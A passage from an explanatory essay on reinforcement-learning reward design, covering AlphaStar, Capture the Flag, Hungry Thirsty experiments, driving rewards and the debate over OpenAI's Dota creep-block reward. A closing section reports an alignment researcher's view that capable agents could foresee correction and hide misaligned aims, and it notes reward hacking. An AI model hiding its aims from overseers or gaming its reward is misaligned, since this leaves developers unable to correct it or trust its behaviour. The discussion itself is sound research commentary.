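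A more serious reply is that researchers can use built-in knowledge to get a first system working and then remove it. Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019), in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which relied on human games and on features designed for Go. Its successor AlphaZero used neither, became stronger at Go and could also learn chess and shogi. This counts against Chollet's claim that using unlimited help to beat humans at a game teaches researchers nothing about generality.

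The evidence that AlphaZero's method was general came from removing the human knowledge used in AlphaGo and applying the method to other games, and AlphaGo's victories could not have provided it. Chollet pointed out in 2019 that, as far as was known, AlphaZero had found no use outside board games.

### AlphaStar and the human build orders

DeepMind's AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues gave it a task reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, without discounting. They also added rewards for playing like a particular human.

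For a training game, the system could pick a recorded human game at random and extract its build order (the first 20 buildings and units, in sequence) and a record of which units, buildings, upgrades and effects appeared at any point. The agent received this summary as an input and earned reward for matching it.

The two parts need different measures of distance. For build orders, the team used edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one sequence into another. If the human built a pylon, a gateway, an assimilator and a cybernetics core, and the agent built a second gateway instead of the assimilator, the distance is one. For the record of what appeared, the team used Hamming distance, which counts the entries that differ between two lists of equal length. If both players used stalkers, but only the human used carriers and only the agent used immortals, the distance is two.

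Each kind of reward was active only 25 percent of the time, and in some training games the agent had no human strategy to follow. The system also learned a separate value estimate for each reward, much like MacGlashan and colleagues' decomposed critic.

The team added these rewards to help exploration. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units does worse at first if it builds aircraft, because it does not yet know how to use them. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct steps needed to use aircraft well. The human build orders kept the agent practicing such strategies.

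AlphaStar used human games in two other ways. It began as a network trained to imitate 971,000 recorded games, and during reinforcement learning it incurred a penalty for moving away from that network's choices. Vinyals and colleagues tested the contributions in a smaller setup with one map and one match-up:

| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
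| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, plus the penalty for departing from imitation | 1,400 |
| The same, plus the build orders and unit records | 1,540 |

The game's built-in "very easy" opponent rates 418 on this scale, so an agent that learned from wins and losses without human data was worse than a program meant for beginners. OpenAI's win-or-loss agents and Straka and colleagues' Generals.io agent did far better in their games, so the result may be specific to StarCraft or to the limited training in this experiment. It does show that AlphaStar's skill is poor evidence that its learning algorithm could have found good StarCraft strategies without human data.

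The last step in the table adds 140 points, which corresponds to winning about 64 percent of games against the version without it. This gain appears to reflect both telling the agent which human strategy to follow and rewarding it for doing so, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. The team also added the components in only one order, and the build orders might have mattered more if they had come before the penalty.

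The full agent reached Grandmaster level, the top league, and was rated above 99.8 percent of ranked human players. It chose its own strategy in those matches, with no build order to follow. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) announced it as the first AI to reach the top league of a widely popular esport without game restrictions. The ratings support this claim about skill, although Vinyals and colleagues note that matches against anonymous opponents do not show how well the agent would withstand people who could study it over many games.

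They also consider the learning algorithm and the training against varied opponents widely applicable, but say that imitation needs many human games and that choosing what to record about a strategy took knowledge of StarCraft. A team applying the method to another game would have to decide again what counts as a build order.

### Capture the Flag: people choose the events, evolution sets the weights

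Another DeepMind project used an automatic search to set the size of each reward. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play Capture the Flag in the shooting game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to take each other's flags, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. The agents saw only the screen image and the points on the game's scoreboard.

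The scoreboard gives points for events such as capturing a flag, so people had already decided which events could carry reward. Each agent had its own weights, which turned those points into the reward it learned from. Training worked on two levels:

1. Each of 30 agents learned by reinforcement learning to raise its own weighted reward, in games with and against the others.
2. The system estimated each agent's skill from its results and replaced weak agents with altered copies of stronger ones, including altered reward weights.

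Suppose one agent's weights favour tagging opponents, which briefly puts them out of play, and another's favour capturing flags. The first may collect more of its own reward by chasing opponents, but if it loses more games, the system replaces it. The outer search therefore adjusts the w of the opening section towards whatever wins matches, so w is no longer the designer's guess.

Agents with evolved rewards became much stronger than strong human players. The best comparison agent with hand-tuned reward weights stopped improving before it reached the strong players' level, and an agent rewarded only for winning learned nothing. After practising for twelve hours against a fixed pair of the evolved agents, two professional game testers playing as a team still won only 25 percent of games.

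The comparison does not isolate the effect of the evolved weights, because the same process also tuned other settings, such as the learning rate, and the evolved agents trained in a varied population, whereas the hand-tuned one played against itself. The complete failure of the agent rewarded only for winning is clearer evidence that agents in this game needed some intermediate reward, at least with the training they received. Humans still helped by choosing the scoring events.

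Evolving the weights strengthens the third claim a little, because a team that moves to a new game no longer has to tune them by hand. But the team still needs a game that scores useful events and enough computing power to train 30 agents at once.

Jaderberg and colleagues tested the agents on maps that neither the agents nor the human players had seen. The computer generated these maps in the same way as the training maps, so success on them is local generalisation by Chollet's standard. This success shows that the agents had not just memorised particular maps, but it doesn't show how they would play under different rules.

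The agents learned some tactics that the points did not specify. For example, they learned to wait in the opponents' base for a flag to reappear, as human players do. A reward for captures gives an agent a reason to wait there.

### Hand-tuned parts on unfamiliar tasks

Designers build knowledge into reward terms and into other parts of training. Hessel and colleagues examined several such design choices that had become standard for Atari video games and replaced each with a component that adapts during learning.

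One standard choice is to clip rewards, so any reward above 1 counts as 1 and any below −1 counts as −1. If a game gives 10 points for a small target and 500 for a large one, an agent trained on clipped rewards gets 1 for hitting either, so it learns to hit targets as often as possible. The adaptive replacement keeps the difference between the rewards and rescales the agent's value estimates to a manageable size. The other standard choices were to use a fixed discount factor, repeat every action four times, and simplify the screen image in a fixed way.

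On 57 Atari games, with eight runs per game, the adaptive parts mostly held their own:

| Hand-tuned choice | Result of the adaptive replacement |
|---|---|
| Repeat each action four times | Almost as good |
| Fixed discount factor | Slightly better |
| Simplified screen image | Better |
| Clipped rewards | Clearly worse overall, better on several games |

Hessel and colleagues suggest that reward clipping helps with more than scale, because rewarding frequent success happens to be a good rule of thumb in many Atari games. In some games, such as Centipede, the agent trained on clipped rewards got stuck with a poor policy.

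The complete adaptive and hand-tuned agents then ran on 28 simulated control tasks without retuning. The adaptive agent did much better on average. Overall, it also beat an agent that other researchers had tuned for those tasks, though that agent scored higher on a few of them. Atari scores alone would not have shown how much the hand-tuned agent depended on choices that suited Atari.

Rewards in this experiment's control tasks already lie between 0 and 1, so clipping them changes nothing. The hand-tuned agent's weakness must have come from its other fixed choices or from the lack of rescaling. The result therefore supports a general warning about tuned components more than one about changed rewards.

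### Rewards that suit one algorithm

A reward can also fit one learning algorithm so closely that it works badly with another on the same task. Booth, Knox and colleagues tested this in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), using a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. Food lies in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and on each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. The true measure of success is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry.

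A reward function in this task is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues generated 5,196 such functions and trained Q-learning agents with each, under different discount factors and learning rates. They ranked the functions by the agents' true success under each setting and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between two learning rates, so a function's rank under one setting was almost no help in predicting its rank under another.

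They found a similar result when they compared four learning algorithms on 107 reward functions that people had written. Of the six pairs of algorithms, the most similar pair had a tau of 0.25, and four pairs had a tau between -0.1 and 0.1.

Those 107 functions came from a study of 30 people with research experience or advanced training in reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry Thirsty. All but one added shaping, even though every available algorithm could learn from the plain measure of success. Fifty-three percent submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least some layouts.

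The usual mistake was to rate each state by how good it seemed, without adding up what an agent could collect over time. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 1 for being neither. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.3 on nearly every step, and the best policy under this reward was to keep drinking forever. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle rode in circles for a similar reason.

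Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants overfitted their reward to their chosen algorithm or settings. They counted anyone who had tried and rejected a reward that did much better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. This may overstate the problem, because it would also include someone who simply picked the worse reward. The grid experiments are better evidence because they changed one thing at a time, but they come from a single toy task.

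If the pattern holds in larger tasks, it makes ablations harder to interpret. When a team tunes a reward while using one algorithm and then removes part of that algorithm, the score may fall because the removed part was useful, or just because the reward suited the original combination.

### Faults in published driving rewards

Most real tasks have no agreed measure of success like the number of steps without hunger. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues therefore developed eight checks that a designer can apply to the reward function itself, regardless of the learning algorithm. They applied the checks to 19 published papers on self-driving cars.

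The first check is for shaping that is not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 rewards included shaping and another two arguably did. Some rewarded the car for staying near the centre of its lane, steering straight or passing other vehicles. One penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. Whether a term is shaping depends on the task. Passing other cars is close to the goal in GT Sophy's races, but on a public road it is at most a way to arrive sooner.

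Two further checks compare the reward with human judgement. The designer can take two drives that people would clearly rank and see whether the better one gets the higher reward. The designer can also calculate how much risk is worth taking under the reward, as was done for GT Sophy's overtaking moves. If, to use invented numbers, a completed trip scores 10, a crash scores −50 and staying parked scores 0, driving has a higher expected reward than staying parked even when one trip in seven ends in a crash. Most, and often all, of the published rewards failed the tests that Knox and colleagues used for the first three checks.

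The remaining checks cover loopholes that trained agents exploit, missing or double-counted outcomes, tuning by trial and error, and incomplete task descriptions. Knox and colleagues treat the last four of the eight checks as warnings, not proof of a fault. Classifying shaping also took judgement, because they had to infer the true goal when a paper didn't state it. A flawed reward does not prove that the trained car drove badly, since training may never have reached the policy that the flaw favours.

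A reward learned from data, like a hand-written one, has to be checked on the behaviour it produces. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* shows mathematically that a learned reward can have a low average error on test data and still produce a policy with high regret, meaning its return falls far short of the best achievable. This happens mainly because a trained agent visits different situations from those in the data. For example, a reward model might overrate one situation by 10 points. If that situation makes up one in a thousand test cases, it adds only 0.01 to the average error, but an agent that learns to seek it out will be over-rewarded by 10 points each time it gets there.

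### Testing what a term contributed

A team that has trained an agent with a special reward term, such as a creep-block reward, can learn a good deal about the second and third claims by running more experiments.

The first experiment is to retrain the agent from scratch without the term. Deleting the term after training does nothing, because the policy does not use the reward while it plays. If blocking appears just as early, the term was unnecessary. If it appears later, the delay measures how much training the term saved. If it never appears, the agent needed the term to learn blocking in that amount of training, though it might still learn it without the term in a longer run. The team should also retune the remaining weights, since it chose them with the term in place. Other terms may encourage blocking indirectly, as a reward for last hits does, so it is also useful to train an agent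 with only the task reward.

Annealing the term to zero and continuing to train tests whether the behaviour is worth keeping under the remaining rewards. If the agent stops blocking and wins as often as before, blocking probably earned the bonus without helping the agent win. If it keeps blocking, the behaviour may be useful, or the agent may have stopped trying alternatives. Training for longer and forcing some exploration can help distinguish these explanations. But annealing cannot show that the agent would have discovered blocking unaided, because the term has already taught it to block.

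Changing the task can test either the agent or the method. To test the agent, the team could alter the game so that delaying the creeps is harmful, and see whether the trained policy still blocks. If the policy can observe the change and adjusts to it, it has learned more than a fixed habit. To test the method, the team would train a new agent on a different game with the same algorithm and settings, as Hessel and colleagues did, and record how much practice it needed. Ideally, someone else would choose the new game after the team had finished designing the method, so the team could not prepare for it. A failure is harder to interpret than a success, because it may mean that the algorithm is weak or only that some setting did not suit the new game.

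The team should repeat all of these runs with new random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's initial network and its random choices. One success is enough to show that discovery is possible, as OpenAI's 2v2 model did for creep blocking, but one failure shows very little. If each run has a 30 percent chance of discovering blocking, five runs will all miss it about 17 percent of the time. Even if ten runs all fail, the true success rate could be as high as about 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

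Repeating an experiment with new random seeds also corrects for results that were extreme by luck. Booth and colleagues picked out a reward function that had averaged 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another. In 30 more trials of each, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, so the difference was real but much smaller than it had first appeared. Repetition cannot correct a bias that all the runs share, such as one that comes from tuning the reward for one algorithm. If a single run takes months, a team may have to repeat the experiment at a smaller scale, where the result may differ.

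The team should report how many versions of the reward it tried, how it chose among them, and how much training each received. The number of versions matters because a search can succeed by luck. If each version independently has a 5 percent chance of producing an impressive behaviour, a team that tries 50 will see at least one success about 92 percent of the time. In a survey of 24 practitioners by Booth and colleagues, 92 percent had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. The team should also report the task return separately from the shaped return, as Knox and colleagues recommend, so that readers can see whether the agent improved at the task or only at collecting bonuses.

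Counting the versions of a reward does not measure how much the designers knew before they wrote the first one. OpenAI Five's count would be low because its reward changed little, but the first version already contained a great deal of knowledge about Dota 2.

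## Is a hand-written incentive cheating or design?

Some critics of OpenAI's Dota bots thought the match was unfair to the human player. Others thought OpenAI had overstated what the bot had learned, or that writing game knowledge into a reward is a poor way to do research. These complaints are easy to confuse, but a creep-blocking reward is quite relevant to the last two and has almost nothing to do with fairness.

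### Unfair match, inflated claim or bad method

The day after the bot beat Dendi, Fuzyll (2017) asked in *Fairness in Man vs. Machine Competitions* whether the contest had been sound science. Fuzyll was criticizing the event, not the work behind the bot. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk heralds the future of AI* listed both the exact distances the bot received from the game's programming interface and its hard-coded techniques as advantages. Exact distances matter for fairness because Dendi had to judge them by eye. A reward used in training, by contrast, gives the bot no extra information or speed during the match. People would not call it cheating if a coach paid a human player for every good creep block in practice.

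An advantage during a match can still affect what an agent has to learn. A bot with perfect aim may win without much strategy, so players who complained about OpenAI Five's precise clicks were partly questioning how much strategy it had learned.

The second complaint is about claims like the one Brockman made to The Verge in 2017, when he said the bot showed that people do not have to teach computers complexity because computers can learn it themselves. The bot did learn to start an attack and cancel it at the last moment, so that the opponent dodged an attack that never came, and this supports his claim. But OpenAI taught the bot the creep block with a separate reward, so that skill is not evidence for it.

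The third complaint is that rewards of this kind produce worse agents, or that researchers learn less by using them. It would apply even if OpenAI had described the bot perfectly.

### Rewarding what, not how

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, give the best-known rule against hand-written incentives: a reward should specify what the agent is to achieve and leave the agent to work out how. In their example, a chess program should be rewarded only for winning, not for taking pieces or controlling the centre. A program rewarded for captures might learn to take pieces even when that loses the game.

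The danger of a capture bonus depends on its weight. Suppose a win earns 1, a draw or loss earns 0, and each capture earns 0.1. A program that can checkmate at once after three captures would finish with 1.3. If it instead captures the rest of the opponent's 15 capturable pieces, it earns 1.5 even if the game ends in a draw. At 0.01 per capture, taking all the pieces earns more on average only if the program still has more than an 88 percent chance of winning afterwards.

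Sutton and Barto recommend putting prior knowledge in the agent's initial policy or initial value estimates rather than in the reward. But Wiewiora showed that, for a learner that keeps its estimates in a table, potential-based shaping has the same effect as changing the initial estimates. A designer who follows their advice and one who adds a potential to the reward can therefore end up with identical agents. Their advice makes most sense as a warning against reward terms that can change the goal.

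Sutton and Barto's rule that a reward should specify what to achieve, not how to achieve it, is also hard to apply without knowing what the designer wants. They suggest a small penalty for jerky motion when a robot arm has to move smoothly. Smoothness is part of the goal there, as clean driving was for GT Sophy. In Dota 2, blocking creeps is only a way to win, so a reward for it clearly specifies how to achieve the goal.

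The creep-block reward was still less risky than the chess example, because it trained only the network for the opening and the team could check in full matches whether the block helped. The rule is therefore a reason to check whether the reward term helps the agent win, but a weak reason to forbid the term. The rule doesn't affect what OpenAI could claim, since a company can also oversell an agent trained only on wins and losses.

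### The long run and the deadline

Sutton made a broader argument in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He wrote that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into their systems, which helps at first but holds back progress in the long run. He argued that methods that use growing computing power for search and learning eventually overtake these systems, and his examples include chess and Go.

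This argues against relying on hand-written terms as a research programme, but it matters much less to a team with a tournament in two weeks. The evidence from games is also mixed. OpenAI's 2v2 model learned to block after training for longer, and AlphaZero, which used no human games, did better than AlphaGo. But the Capture the Flag agent rewarded only for winning learned nothing, and the AlphaStar agent trained without human data was weaker than a program for beginners. Sutton could reply that more computing power would have fixed both failures. He may be right, but no experiment of a fixed size could provide evidence against that reply.

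OpenAI Five only partly supports his view. After the June 2018 announcement, Irpan wrote that he had expected the long matches to require something beyond PPO, the standard learning algorithm that OpenAI used. PPO proved to be enough at a very large scale, so Irpan raised his estimate of hardware's share in AI progress from about half to about 60 percent. The agent's success is good evidence that scale can replace a new algorithm. It is much weaker evidence that scale can replace a hand-written reward, because the agent had a detailed reward function.

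Irpan's first post, in August 2017, contains a milder objection. Irpan called shaping one of the big ways to add knowledge of a problem and did not fault its use, but wrote that it would be "even cooler" if the bot had learned such complex behaviour from wins and losses alone.

The same post helps explain why people disagree about how much this matters. Researchers build game-playing programs either to prove that a computer can win or to develop new learning techniques. Irpan describes a program that learned nothing but completed Pokémon Red in record time by following a flowchart a person had designed. The creep-block reward is a detail to someone who wants to know whether a machine can beat Dendi, but it removes one of the more interesting results for someone who wants to know what self-play can discover.

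### Spending the learning where it is needed

Brockman defended hand-made parts on practical grounds. He told Y Combinator that much of a designer's job is to focus the model's capacity and learning on the interesting parts of the problem "that you can't script".

Rafal Jozefowicz, an engineer on the Dota 2 project, spent about three months on a scripted bot. According to Sidor, the team then built a reinforcement learning bot in a week or two, and it beat the scripted one. This suggests that programmers' knowledge of the game was a poor substitute for learning. A reward term combines the two, because the designer decides that slowing the creeps is worth learning and the agent works out the movements.

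Brockman's principle is easier to apply in hindsight than in advance, because a designer has to guess which skills the agent won't learn by itself. The 2v2 model, for example, later learned the skill that had received special treatment. A team that guesses too cautiously will supply things the agent could have learned, and may never find out.

The best argument for the designers is that testing whether an agent needs shaping is slow and expensive. OpenAI's 1v1 agent trained about ten times more slowly on wins and losses alone, so a two-week experiment would take about 20 weeks. For the five-hero system, the writer Gwern quoted a Google employee's 2018 estimate that renting the computers would cost about $2,500 an hour, or $420,000 a week. Gwern thought the shaping might be unnecessary, since a win-or-loss reward had trained the 1v1 bot reasonably well, but considered it sensible, given the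 expense, to get an agent working first and simplify it last.

That is a good order of work if the team does eventually simplify. OpenAI partly did this for OpenAI Five in a small test of a win-or-loss reward, but it published no such test for the creep block.

### Knowledge in the rest of the training

Defenders of reward terms can also point out that designers put knowledge into the rest of the system. During the week of The International in 2017, OpenAI's team noticed that the bot had no input showing when an opponent was teleporting away. A human player can see this on the screen, but the bot received only the list of numbers its designers had chosen, so the team had to add that input. People also decided what actions the bot could take and which item builds it would practise with. OpenAI wrote that August that improvements had come from every part of the system, including new input features.

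Choices about what an agent observes can make its learned behaviour less surprising, just as a reward can. The heroes in OpenAI Five cooperated even though they could not send each other messages, but each one received detailed data on its teammates. If a teammate's mana had dropped and one of its spells had just become unavailable, the network could work out that the teammate had cast that spell. In a 2018 post, Irpan did not object to the agent receiving this data, but found the cooperation less surprising because of it.

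This defence strengthens the complaint about inflated claims, because if the inputs and the practice games also contain human help, OpenAI had more to disclose.

If the complaint is about method, reward terms also differ from other kinds of help because they can make a worse policy optimal, and then even perfect learning leads to the wrong behaviour. An extra input may slow learning, but it does not carry this risk because the agent can learn to ignore it. The usefulness of the teleport input is therefore no evidence that a creep-block reward is safe.

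### Is it enough to disclose the term?

Denny Britz, an AI researcher who had written a popular blog post about the match, told The Verge that it was hard to judge the size of the achievement without more technical details. More information could answer that objection. Irpan raised the same concern in the 2017 post, and by June 2018 had written that OpenAI's new announcement contained enough detail.

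In a 2019 online discussion of the OpenAI Five paper, one reader proposed that every such paper open with six plain statements. One would distinguish the part of the problem people had encoded by hand from the part the system had learned. The others would cover the model's inputs, its outputs, its size, the restrictions on the task, and the method of evaluation.

On this view a hand-written term is legitimate as long as the team reports it, but reports vary greatly in detail. Sam Altman, in *Reinforcement Learning Progress* (2018), wrote of OpenAI Five that "we did design the reward functions, of course". That is honest, but it would be true whether the team rewarded winning or every step of a creep block. OpenAI's posts on the 1v1 bot name the creep-block reward but don't give its formula. The reward table for OpenAI Five gives both formulas and weights. Only an ablation, such as the GT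 Sophy team's runs without collision penalties, shows what a term contributed.

Reporting and ablating a reward term almost completely answers the complaint about inflated claims. It helps less with the complaint about method, because a designer can publish the full reward and still have an agent that rides in circles. A team that can't run the ablation can still claim that its agent blocks creeps well, but not that its method would have discovered creep blocking.

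### When the best reward is not the goal

The arguments so far mostly assume that an ideal reward would faithfully copy the designer's goal. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) disputes this. Barto also co-wrote the chess rule, and later editions of the textbook describe the paper's experiments with approval, so he and his co-author evidently did not treat the rule as absolute.

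Singh and colleagues separate two functions. The reward r is what the agent learns from. The fitness F is the designer's own score for everything the agent does over its lifetime, a term they borrow from evolution. An agent with reward r in a given environment produces a history h, and the optimal reward is

r* = the available r that makes the average of F(h) highest,

where the average runs over the environments in which the agent might have to live. The answer depends on the agent as well as the task, because another learner would produce a different history from the same reward.

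They tested this in the Hungry Thirsty world that Booth and colleagues later used, in which an agent cannot eat while it is thirsty. Fitness was the number of steps without hunger, and the positions of the food and water varied between agents. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions on Q-learning agents with lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
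| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent loses an extra 0.04 per step while it is thirsty, although drinking adds nothing to fitness. Every reward function that beat the best one based on hunger alone had a penalty of this kind, and the advantage disappeared if the penalty was much larger or smaller. Under some other reward functions, agents were thirsty far less of the time but did not eat often enough.

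The comparison is reasonably fair to the plain goal. The simplest hunger-based rewards, which gave zero for being hungry, did very badly. Singh and colleagues suspected that these rewards did not produce the extra exploration that negative rewards cause when all value estimates start near zero. But the thirst penalty also beat the best hunger-based reward, which could use negative values.

In a second experiment, food was hidden in boxes, and an agent could eat it only in the single step after opening a closed box. In one version, the boxes held no food for the first 10,000 steps. The best of about 54,000 reward functions made opening boxes attractive in itself. Agents with that reward practised on empty boxes and began to eat at nearly their full rate as soon as food appeared, while agents rewarded only for eating had to start learning then.

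### Rewards that make up for an agent's limits

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue that a different reward helps because real agents can look only so far ahead or remember only so much, and a suitable reward can compensate for these limits.

One agent had to find worms at the ends of three corridors and could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. Sorg and colleagues added a reward for actions it had not taken recently in its current position. This helped when the agent could plan only a few steps ahead, because it then searched the corridors systematically when no worm was within range. At some planning depths, the added reward helped as much as planning two more steps ahead. An agent that could plan eight steps ahead could always find a path to a worm, and no added reward improved its performance.

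In a harder version, the agent could not see a worm until it reached it and did not remember where it had already looked. The differences over 200,000 steps were very large:

| Agent | Worms eaten, approximately |
|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | 2 |
| Acting at random | 1,200 |
| Best added reward | 14,900 |
| Able to keep track of places searched | 23,100 |

The best reward weighted an action's novelty nearly seven times as heavily as eating. A reader who didn't know the agent's limits might think the designer had overlooked the goal of eating worms.

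These results weaken the objection that a hand-written term is a bad method simply because it differs from the goal. In this framework, the reward is part of the agent, like its memory or its learning rate, and the designer judges it by fitness. A creep-block reward is good design if it makes the bot win more often. OpenAI may well have met that standard, but nobody outside the company can tell without an ablation.

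The framework does not support claims that an agent discovered a behaviour on its own. The agents that practised on empty boxes did so because a search over tens of thousands of rewards had found one that encouraged it. Some of the credit for a behaviour belongs to the source of the reward, whether that is an automatic search or a person who wrote the term by hand.

Finding a good reward also takes computation. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues call the earlier results weak mitigation because they show only that helpful rewards exist. Testing 3,240 reward functions for one lifetime each in the Hungry Thirsty world takes 243 million steps, compared with 75,000 for a single agent's lifetime. A person who knows the task can skip most of that search, which is a practical reason for writing rewards by hand.

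Sorg and colleagues also conjecture that the benefit disappears once an agent has no relevant limits. If so, a term that was good design for one agent may be useless for its successor. OpenAI Five's lane assignments may be an example, since they made little difference when the team tested them later. So a team that keeps improving its agent has reason to repeat its ablations.

### Who sets the reward in 2025 and 2026

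The newer dispute is about systems meant to act for people outside games. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Sutton predict that agents will eventually learn mainly from their own experience instead of human data. They think rewards are plentiful because the world is full of measurements such as costs, exam results and heart rates.

A single fixed measurement would not produce an assistant that does whatever its user asks. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest a neural network that selects and combines measurements to suit the request. The reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps walked if the user wants to get fitter, or on exam results if the user wants to learn Spanish. The user's reported satisfaction would correct the network over time.

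The design has two levels, much like Singh and colleagues' framework, with satisfaction in place of fitness. Sorg, Singh and Lewis had already treated the reward as something to improve during the agent's lifetime, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*. The proposal is also consistent with Sutton's opposition to built-in knowledge, since nobody writes down how to get fit. But people still choose the goal and judge the result, and the measurements can mislead, as when shaking a step counter adds steps.

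An alignment researcher, who studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, replied that the proposal leaves the main problem unsolved. Today, designers who see a boat circling in a lagoon can change its reward and retrain it. The researcher expects this to fail with agents that plan well enough to foresee the correction, because an agent whose aims differ from its designers' would have a reason to hide them. One participant in the discussion that followed was more hopeful, arguing that companies may have to solve most reward hacking anyway before their systems can become extremely capable. Another expected fixes to work in the cases developers test but fail in extreme ones. Experiments on current systems cannot settle this disagreement because it concerns much more capable agents.

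A learned reward would also be harder to disclose. A reader can inspect a formula for delaying creeps, but OpenAI had to compare large numbers of answers to find that its Nerdy reward favoured goblins. If a reward kept changing with each user's feedback, readers would learn very little from a list of its terms, and the developer would have to record the measurements, the feedback and each version of the network.

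Designers still write reward terms by hand. Moonshot's temporary reward for creating sub-agents in Kimi K2.5 fits the idea of a hand-written term as an aid for a limited learner. Straka and colleagues' final Generals.io agent needed no such term, although its designers still helped it by choosing the starting positions.
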